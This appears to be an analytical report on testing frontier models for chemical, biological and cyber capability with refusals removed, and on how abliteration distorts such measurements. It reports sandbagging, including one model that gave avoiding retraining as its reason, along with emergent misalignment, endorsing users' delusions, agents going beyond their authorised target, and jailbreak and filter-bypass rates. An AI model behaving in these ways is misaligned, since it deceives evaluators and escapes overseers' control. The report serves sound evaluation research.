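Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot for the automated CB-1 tests, the red-teaming and the uplift trials. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final Mythos 5 because it did not expect refusals to lower those scores.

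| Automated test | Version | Result | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Helpful-only | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Helpful-only | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Helpful-only | 0.56 | 0.221 (expert average) |
| Evading DNA screening | Helpful-only | Viable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens | All 10 on at least one screening method |
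| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Final Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile, then the best person |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Final Mythos 5 | Above a specialised protein model | The protein model's score |

Refusals could have distorted these results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model's score would have fallen from 0.56 to about 0.20, just below the expert average, if it had refused 65% of the questions at random.

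Even with refusal removed, not every score is a reliable measure of capability. On the first virology task, Mythos 5 scored below two older Claude models, which had reached 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic doesn't regard the drop as a loss of ability, because it found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than one of them and often skipped small steps that earn points under the marking guide. The snapshot also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this was too rare to change its conclusions.

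The automated scores only modestly influenced the CB-1 decision. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed this threshold. It treats Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default because it could not rule out CB-1 for less capable models.

The shell-prediction test, which used harmless viruses from gene therapy, has also become too easy to distinguish between recent models. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beats the protein model. Anthropic instead gave weight to whether models did worse on the test when they also received potentially misleading training data. Some older models did, but Mythos 5 did not.

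### Chemists and biologists with Mythos 5

Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently in a trial on new chemical agents, seven with the helpful-only model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, and graders mostly rated that uplift as moderate. With groups this small, a standard rank-based test could reach statistical significance only if the control did better in at most one of the 21 possible pairings of a model user with a control. The card doesn't report results for these pairings, so the trial is better evidence that the model helped than of how much it helped.

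In a separate biological trial, five teams each had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of a catastrophic scenario. All five chose the same broad class of agent, and reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial, so the reported uplift depends largely on the teams' own estimates of what they would have managed without the model.

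Anthropic got its strongest evidence of CB-2 capability from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

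Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time, and they could still do so by luck if specialists had a small advantage. There was also no group working without a model, which would have shown how large the specialists' advantage normally is. The graders judged only written plans, which nobody carried out.

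The participants in this exercise used the final Mythos 5, which still had its refusal training. Nothing in a plan to protect crops would trigger a refusal, so the best evidence that the model could replace rare expertise did not depend on removing refusal. This helps explain why Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers that restrict advanced biology whatever the user's purpose.

### Significant uplift below the CB-2 threshold

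Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which requires a model to replace rare experts, though it calls this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thinks that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible because a model that can't replace a rare expert could still help a team that already employs one to work faster and have a better chance of success.

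The case for CB-2 rested on the crop exercise, the shell-prediction test and the views of outside experts. Several of the experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Anthropic accepts that the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Two weaknesses in Mythos 5 counted most heavily against CB-2. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also had poor strategic judgement. It often identified a flaw in a user's plan and continued anyway, and it underestimated how errors would add up over a long project.

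Chemists found that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures. An expert team can do this, but a novice would struggle to, so the model may be much more useful to the team.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test the biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it does not know whether they would work. It gave less weight to short tests because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined evaluations. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, but they would apply to almost any pre-release result, including one from a model that had in fact crossed it.

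### Opus 5.5 and what the filters leave behind

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reaches the same decision, that the model meets CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases this largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Across the chemical and biological tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

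The uncertainty in the earlier decision therefore carries over to this one. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that experts mostly thought Mythos 5.1 could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some rated it as high as a knowledgeable specialist, and none considered it a world-leading expert. The commentary says Anthropic was not very confident that the model was below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, which ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5, as outside evaluators of the new model.

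Anthropic also tested how well a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. To see what the ordinary Opus 5.5 would agree to do, Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent with its refusal training intact but without the extra production safeguards. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A developer can therefore make a new model easier to misuse without anyone removing refusal. The developer can compensate with filters, but an open-weight release would lose them.

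In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every internal test that Anthropic reports, but showed no sign of developing new kinds of attack. Anthropic made its filters temporarily stricter than it would like, which means they block more harmless requests.

The cyber results for the Mythos 5 generation come closer to the before-and-after comparison that Bowen and colleagues want. Anthropic found that without the filters, the model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as turning software flaws into working attacks. With the filters, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because in Anthropic's own apps Fable 5 passes requests flagged by its cyber filters to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming interface blocks these requests unless the developer has set up such a fallback.

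A user who bypasses a filter of this kind gains only the difference in capability between the two models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. Bypassing the filter would therefore add nine points if Opus 4.8 answered every question as the fallback, compared with 56 points if the filter blocked every question. Fable 5 still blocks requests that its older classifiers identify as seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons.

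### OpenAI's Critical designation for Astra

OpenAI's scale has a Critical level above High. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human direction at each stage.

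OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 browser flaws. The most capable US models had averaged 76% in July. The tested version must have attempted every flaw to get a perfect score, so refusal cannot have lowered its result. An ordinary customer may not be able to get the same help from the public product.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the designation meant that the model needed strong safeguards even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored all its tool use and paused any work that did not comply. These measures matter for helpful-only testing because a helpful-only version is worth stealing.

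OpenAI ran most of its safety tests with refusal training in place and the filters off. The cyber refusal rates mentioned earlier for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

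A model that refuses most single attempts can still fail often against a user who keeps trying. At Astra's rate of 91.5%, a model would resist all of ten independent attempts only 41% of the time. OpenAI's test with longer conversations accounts for this by counting a success only if the model avoids harmful help in every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so its compliance rate depends on the user.

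Some tests would make no sense with a helpful-only version. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test is meant to measure what a model does on its own initiative, so the model must have the training that normally governs its behaviour.

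OpenAI has kept the distinction between help with known threats and more advanced capability in its later reporting. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capability.

### Developers that reported less

Bowen and colleagues surveyed the main developers in early 2025 and found that few reported results for both the released version of a model and a version without refusal. OpenAI's system card for o1 included both sets of results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, with scores and descriptions of the methods. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models and reported whether they had crossed certain thresholds. It did not specify how often those versions refused, and it published no matching results for the released models.

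Meta published much less about Llama 3.1. It described its chemical and biological tests publicly in one sentence, reporting that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from the 405-billion-parameter model. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether Meta had tested a version that refused. The omission is serious because anyone can download the model, and Dombrowski and colleagues largely removed its refusals with a short round of training. If Meta tested the refusing version, any capable user could change the behavior it measured.

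Meta also described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", although the tested models still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to use a common definition of a pre-mitigation model as one that complies with every request it can help with.

Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Although the model was closed, Google let customers train it further on data of their choice, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. The reported results therefore left out a plausible route to misuse. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models people could download, published no detailed safety evaluations, with or without safeguards.

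Independent testers in 2025 mostly had access only to the released versions. By June 2026, SecureBio was able to test GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusal, and Anthropic says that it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. But even the long Mythos 5 card lacks something important that Bowen and colleagues asked for, a direct comparison of the helpful-only snapshot with the final model. Anthropic says only that it expects the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities.

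Publishing detailed results on weapons tasks could help an attacker choose a model or a method. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers share sensitive details with government bodies and publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. The public would then know what the developer decided but could not check its reasoning, which is the difficulty METR had with OpenAI's criteria for gpt-oss.

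### From closed models to altered open ones

The helpful-only results estimate what people could do with a closed model if they obtained it without its refusals and filters. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. However, it does not believe such states are making this a priority.

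None of these results come from an abliterated open model. Anthropic and OpenAI make helpful-only versions with their own data and methods, while outsiders have to alter a finished model and may damage it. Most open models are also less capable to begin with. The Mythos 5 findings would apply to a downloadable model only if it were about as good at the same work and kept that ability after someone removed its refusal.

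The trials also don't show how much of the uplift depends on removing refusal, because Anthropic compared people using the helpful-only model with people using the internet and did not repeat the trial with the ordinary model. No group used an existing open model, so the trials can't show what a stolen or leaked Mythos 5 would add to the free alternatives. SecureBio's DNA-screening test does isolate the effect of refusal, but it covers a single task and involves no human users.

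Refusal may be a fairly small obstacle for a well-resourced team. Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, and it showed some of its strongest abilities in the crop exercise with refusal in place. A team of specialists could present much of its work as ordinary research and check the answers itself. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, such a team would get most of the benefit without removing refusal, and removal would mainly help with the steps it could not disguise. A novice who doesn't know how to break a dangerous project into harmless questions would depend more on removal, but would be less likely to notice when the altered model was wrong.

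## Whether a refusal-removed model shows what its parent can do

Evaluators often give a refusal-removed model the dangerous tasks that its parent declines, and treat its score as a measure of what the parent could do if it did not refuse. This works only if removing refusal changed nothing else about the model and the test brought out the model's full ability.

Three errors can make the score too low. The alteration may have damaged the model. The model may still evade requests, or answer them so thinly that the answer is useless, without ever refusing. Or the testers may have missed a skill that appears only with tools, better prompts or further training. A rough formula shows how these errors combine:

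measured score = parent's full capability × share undamaged × share answered in earnest × share elicited

Suppose the parent could do 60% of the tasks at its best, and the three shares are 90%, 80% and 70% (all invented figures). Multiplying these together gives the altered model a score of about 30%, half the true figure, though no single error looks alarming. The shares are not independent, since a damaged model may also ramble or stop early. But correcting one error leaves the others, so an evaluator has to look for each.

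### Losses on reasoning tests

Abliteration has done more damage to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, than to models that answer more or less directly. The Llama and Qwen models in the earlier results are of the second kind, and they kept their WMDP accuracy after abliteration. OpenAI's anti-refusal version of gpt-oss-120b also kept its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but OpenAI used its own training system rather than abliteration.

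Researchers abliterated four open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and about 20 billion parameters: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. They compared each with its parent on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's questions), and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini (a collection of difficult reasoning problems). The abliterated model scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically losing 5 to 30% of its parent's score.

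The error bars in this experiment cover one standard error in each direction, so many of the individual losses could be due to chance. If a model gets half of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right in a single pass, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 5 points. A fall from 50% to 45%, a tenth of the parent's score, would be only one standard error. AIME has just 30 problems, so its results are even less precise unless the model attempts each problem many times.

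The overall pattern is stronger evidence. If abliteration made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, the altered models would do worse in at least ten of the 12 comparisons only about 2% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because three tests of the same model are not independent. The experiment still gives fairly good reason to think that abliteration weakened reasoning in these models, but little indication of how much it weakened any one of them.

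Guessing can also hide part of the loss on GPQA, as it does on WMDP. Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A fall from 60% to 54% is therefore a loss of one-tenth of the total score but about one-sixth of the score above guessing.

Long tasks magnify the loss further. If a parent succeeds at each step of a task 95% of the time, it completes ten steps 60% of the time. If removing refusal cuts that per-step rate by a tenth, to 85.5%, the altered model completes all ten only 21% of the time. An altered model that looks slightly worse than its parent on short questions may therefore be a poor guide to what the parent could do in a long cyber operation.

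The amount of damage also depends on how the edit is made. The researchers tried two variants on each model. With the first, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish about 40% of its attempts at harmful requests, sometimes because its reasoning looped endlessly or became gibberish. With the second, it failed to finish 4%, compared with 2% for the parent. The losses on the reasoning tests come from the second variant, so a model can lose some reasoning ability without obviously malfunctioning.

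### Damage that general tests miss

How much abliteration damages a model's abilities varies by model and by subject. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) compared small models with their abliterated versions. Qwen 2.5 lost 20 points on a test of whether actions are morally acceptable, which left it near the 50% expected from guessing, but only 1.3 points on a test of everyday reasoning. The Llama model gained 0.9 points on that reasoning test, and the paper found little damage to Llama-based models in general.

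Qwen's score on the moral test could have fallen because the model became inclined to call every action acceptable, rather than because it forgot anything. That bias would also produce a score of about 50% on an evenly balanced test. Erasing a signal connected with refusing harmful requests could plausibly create it, though the score alone can't confirm this.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration changed a model's scores on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and instruction-following by at most one point. Its translation scores fell by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. An evaluator who ran only the general tests would have missed this loss.

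For hazardous work, the most relevant question is whether the model can still write a correct technical procedure. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama only 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 8 for harmless chemistry procedures, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6 for published procedures that experts had checked. Llama's score has so little room to fall that comparing Llama with an abliterated copy on this scale could hardly reveal serious damage.

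### Changes in how altered models decide

An altered model can keep its knowledge and still use it differently. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models play the research director of an investment fund. Each model read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate, bet on whether a Warsaw stock would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. The direction of a stock over a week is close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect inclination more than skill.

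The experiment compared Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion) with abliterated copies. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 stocks over 18 weeks with five attempts per stock each week. The parent models never refused the task.

| Measure | Gemma: parent to altered | Qwen: parent to altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the stock will rise | 12.2 points more | 7.4 points more |
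| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.008 lower | 0.109 higher |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | Nearly 100% for both | About 95% to 55% |

The market's rise over the period can't explain the extra optimism, because each altered model was given the same evidence as its parent. Both altered models were also more optimistic than their parents in the weeks when the market fell. Neither was any better than its parent at picking stocks. Both could still follow instructions. All four models gave every answer in the required format, and the only notable decline was that altered Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its answer in 85% of cases, down from 95%.

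The result for optimism is the most reliable because Fafuła registered the prediction in advance. A prediction about low confidence failed, and the list of uncertainty words was made after the run. Confidence shifted in opposite directions, but the contrast is less striking because Gemma's average moved by less than one-hundredth of the scale.

Fafuła argues that the changes must be side effects, because the parents had no refusals to remove. But refusal training may also make a model more cautious on tasks it accepts, and the edit could have weakened that caution. The experiment also lacked a control that erased a random direction of similar size, like the one Isaac and Gervais used in their security tests. Without one, it can't show whether the refusal signal is specifically linked to optimism or whether many edits would shift a model's decisions. Both altered copies came from the same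 outside developer, whose exact procedure is not public. The models were also tested on only one task, in Polish.

Even so, the experiment is a reason not to judge a stand-in by its knowledge alone. Dangerous projects also require decisions about which approach to try, when to check a result and when to give up. A more optimistic model might overlook a flaw that its parent would have caught, so testing it would underestimate the parent. In a cyber test that allows unlimited attempts, optimism might instead keep the model going until it succeeded. Nobody has shown that the shift in stock bets carries over to either kind of work.

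### Answers that comply without helping

A model can stop refusing entirely and still not provide the content a tester wanted. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, either by refusing or by giving the party's view. Researchers studying helpful-only models asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and an abliterated copy about such subjects, with reasoning switched on. The table's last column is the remainder after the first two columns.

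| Model | Refuses | Gives the party's view | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 21% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Abliterated | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |

Abliteration eliminated the model's refusals, but the altered model still gave the party's view in nearly every answer, and the share of uncensored answers did not rise. With reasoning switched off, that share did rise, but only from 0.5% to 8.5%. The edit evidently stopped the model from refusing without changing what it had learned to assert.

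Something similar could happen with dangerous subjects. Developers increasingly train models to give a general answer and leave out operational detail, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If someone abliterated an open-weight model trained this way, it might answer every question and still omit the detail. An evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know it. The Qwen result makes this plausible, but that experiment covered political questions, not weapons questions.

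The experiment on reasoning models shows how much the choice of edit can matter. It included 24 harmful prompts that all four parents consistently refused. StrongREJECT, the automated grader that Dombrowski and colleagues also used, scored each answer between 0 and 1. The smaller DeepSeek model based on Llama averaged 0.29 after one variant of the edit and 0.89 after the other. Nearly all its answers were complete in both cases, so unfinished text can't account for the gap. An evaluator who tried only the less effective variant would have seriously underestimated what the model would provide.

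Unfinished answers cause a different problem. The gpt-oss-20b variant that failed to finish 40% of the time averaged 0.56 because the researchers scored unfinished attempts as zero. Its completed answers must have averaged about 0.94. Both figures are correct, but a user who can retry would get results closer to 0.94.

High grades don't prove that an answer is useful either. In one example, the altered Llama-based model's reasoning about an attack on an aircraft drew on films and described success as highly unlikely, yet the grader gave the answer 0.98. StrongREJECT judges whether an answer engages with a request in specific terms, so someone who knows the subject would have to judge whether the method would work.

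A parent model can also omit information without refusing, which can make it look less capable than it is. In the criminal-law study, automated judges flagged 12.3% of the parent's summaries for softening or omitting unpleasant content, compared with 3.7% of the abliterated model's. A manual check found that the parent sometimes left out crucial details of an offence. Removing refusal made the summaries more faithful to the originals, but a test that recorded only refusals would have shown no difference.

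### Unintended traits in helpful-only models

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a helpful-only version with its own data, but that training can also change more than refusal. The team that measured Qwen's censorship examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a publicly available helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and the abliterated Qwen3.5.

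The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. It and the altered Qwen3-32B also tended to express regret when the user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given. Most of the models endorsed users' delusions. This could matter in a test of planning, because a model that endorses whatever the user believes is unlikely to point out that a plan won't work.

Some of the models showed emergent misalignment, where narrow training leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. The altered Qwen3-32B recommended dangerous or criminal actions in reply to ordinary questions. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 did this much less, and mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so it could help users better.

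The most worrying result for measuring capability came from Opus 4.5. The team gave models simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did worse far more often than the ordinary version, which frequently recognised the set-up as a test. Such underperformance, known as sandbagging, would lower a dangerous-capability score just as damage to the model does. But the team gave the model a goal and a reason to fail, so the result doesn't show that the model would sandbag in an ordinary evaluation.

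To find out where these traits come from, the researchers trained three models of their own on examples of complying with harmful requests, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no flagrant misalignment, which suggests that the compliance examples caused it. OpenAI found a related effect when it rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. Misalignment spread to other subjects, most strongly in a helpful-only version of the model. This suggests that helpful-only models may be more susceptible to bad training. But because the experiment rewarded harmful behaviour directly, it does not show that removing refusal is enough by itself to cause misalignment.

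The researchers addressed this by teaching the model a consistent helpful-only character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how such a model should behave, and trained the model on questions and answers about it. In a more extensive version, they also trained it on synthetic documents based on the constitution. Both versions reduced misalignment, regret and, in the Qwen models, censorship, while keeping compliance high. They also made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests when a developer instructed them to.

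The remedy did not stop models from endorsing delusions, and the version with synthetic documents sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) more often. Its outputs sometimes included a made-up reason for sandbagging, such as avoiding further retraining, even when the researchers had given it no goal. So the model with the most coherent character may not give the most accurate measure of capability. Developers who use this method still need to check for sandbagging.

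### Skill that appears only with tools or training

Even an undamaged and fully compliant model may score well below its potential. Asking an abliterated model questions in a chat window shows what a casual user would get. A well-resourced attacker could get more from it by adding a search tool, letting it run code, making many attempts or training it on the type of task involved.

In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues credited most of the biology version's improvement to the combination of anti-refusal training and web browsing, so a test without browsing would have missed part of it. In the security tests by Isaac and Gervais, training small models on examples raised the score far more than erasing a refusal direction (abliteration) did. The abliterated version badly understated what the small models could do if they already had most of the skill and needed to learn only what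 a good answer looked like, but not if the examples taught them new skills.

When a test uses further training, any improvement may come from a skill the model already had or from knowledge the training supplied. Training on material that can't contain the answers can help separate the two. *Deep Ignorance* did this with encyclopedia articles, which restored performance in an unlearned model but not in the filtered ones. A large recovery from unrelated or purely formal training suggests that the skill was already there. If the model improves only after training on the relevant papers, the training probably supplied the knowledge. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know both results, because an attacker can use either kind of training.

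Repeated attempts can also show skill that a single attempt would miss. Counting a success in any of ten attempts gives a fair estimate of a model's usefulness in a computer attack, where the attacker can see whether an exploit worked. The same method would overstate the model's usefulness for a biology protocol, because a novice with ten different answers might have no way to pick out the right one.

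### Comparing parent and altered model on harmless tasks

The most direct check for damage is to give both models harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones and are similar in length and format. For a test about dangerous laboratory work, the models could look for errors in ordinary protocols, which gpt-oss never refused to do. A trivia quiz can't rule out damage to a model's ability to plan, and a general knowledge exam would not have shown the fall in TruthfulQA scores.

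Suppose a parent scores 60% on the harmless tasks and its altered version scores 51%, or 85% as much. If the altered version then scores 34% on the dangerous tasks, the parent's score on those tasks would be roughly 34 divided by 0.85, or 40%. This assumes that the edit lowered both scores by the same proportion, but it may have lowered the dangerous-task score more. The estimate is still better than treating 34% as the parent's limit.

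Both models should answer the same questions, because the evaluator can then count the questions on which they differ. Imagine that out of 200 questions, the parent alone gets 20 right and the altered model alone gets 12 right. The altered model's loss is 4 points, and the standard error is

√(20 + 12 − (20 − 12)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1.5 points to a loss of about 9.5. A report could truthfully say that it found no significant difference, but it would not have ruled out substantial damage. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and ask enough questions to exclude it.

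The comparison also fails if the two models run under different conditions. In Fafuła's first run, the altered copy of Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the text each model received, then discarded the run and repeated it. An earlier pilot compared copies compressed with different software, and its main finding, about lost doubt, did not reappear in a clean comparison. Anyone who downloads an altered model should check its files and settings before attributing a difference to the loss of refusal.

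Evaluators can edit a random direction in the same way as a further control. If the random edit lowers scores on harmless tasks as much as abliteration does, the damage comes from disturbing the weights in general. Evaluators can also remove refusal by more than one method. An attacker can keep the best result, so the highest score is the relevant one, provided it holds up on a fresh set of questions and wasn't just luck.

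Evaluators have to read the answers to detect evasions. Experts can sort the answers into correct, wrong, vague, unfinished and refused, which a single compliance rate doesn't distinguish. When an answer is vague, the evaluator can ask for the missing detail and see whether the model supplies it. Evaluators can also compare the altered model with its parent on dangerous questions reworded so that the parent will answer them. If the parent does better on those, the altered model is a poor stand-in, whatever its refusal rate.

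### When a low score is reassuring

An altered model's low scores are reassuring when it performs as well as its parent on closely matched harmless tasks, gives full answers that experts judge to be wrong, and improves little with tools, repeated attempts and relevant training. The ProtocolQA test of gpt-oss came fairly close to meeting this standard, because refusals played no part in it and the model still scored below the median scientist after relevant training. The result is decent evidence of a real limit in August 2025, though only on harmless protocols.

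A low score from a downloaded abliterated model in a plain chat window is much weaker evidence. It may accurately measure that copy, and someone who uses the copy in the same way will probably get equally poor help. But another person can remove refusal with less damage, and a skilled team can add tools and training. A developer deciding whether to release the weights can therefore learn little from one clumsy alteration about the worst that others could do with them.

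High scores need fewer of these checks than low ones, because damage, evasion and weak elicitation can hide a capability but can't create one. If an abliterated model solves a difficult problem correctly, the parent's weights almost certainly held most of what it needed, unless the answer came from a search tool or had leaked into the training data. This is less certain for a version with further training, which may have taught it the skill. Evaluators therefore have to work harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. Evidence that an open-weight model is safe also becomes less reliable over time, since anyone can test the same weights again with better methods.
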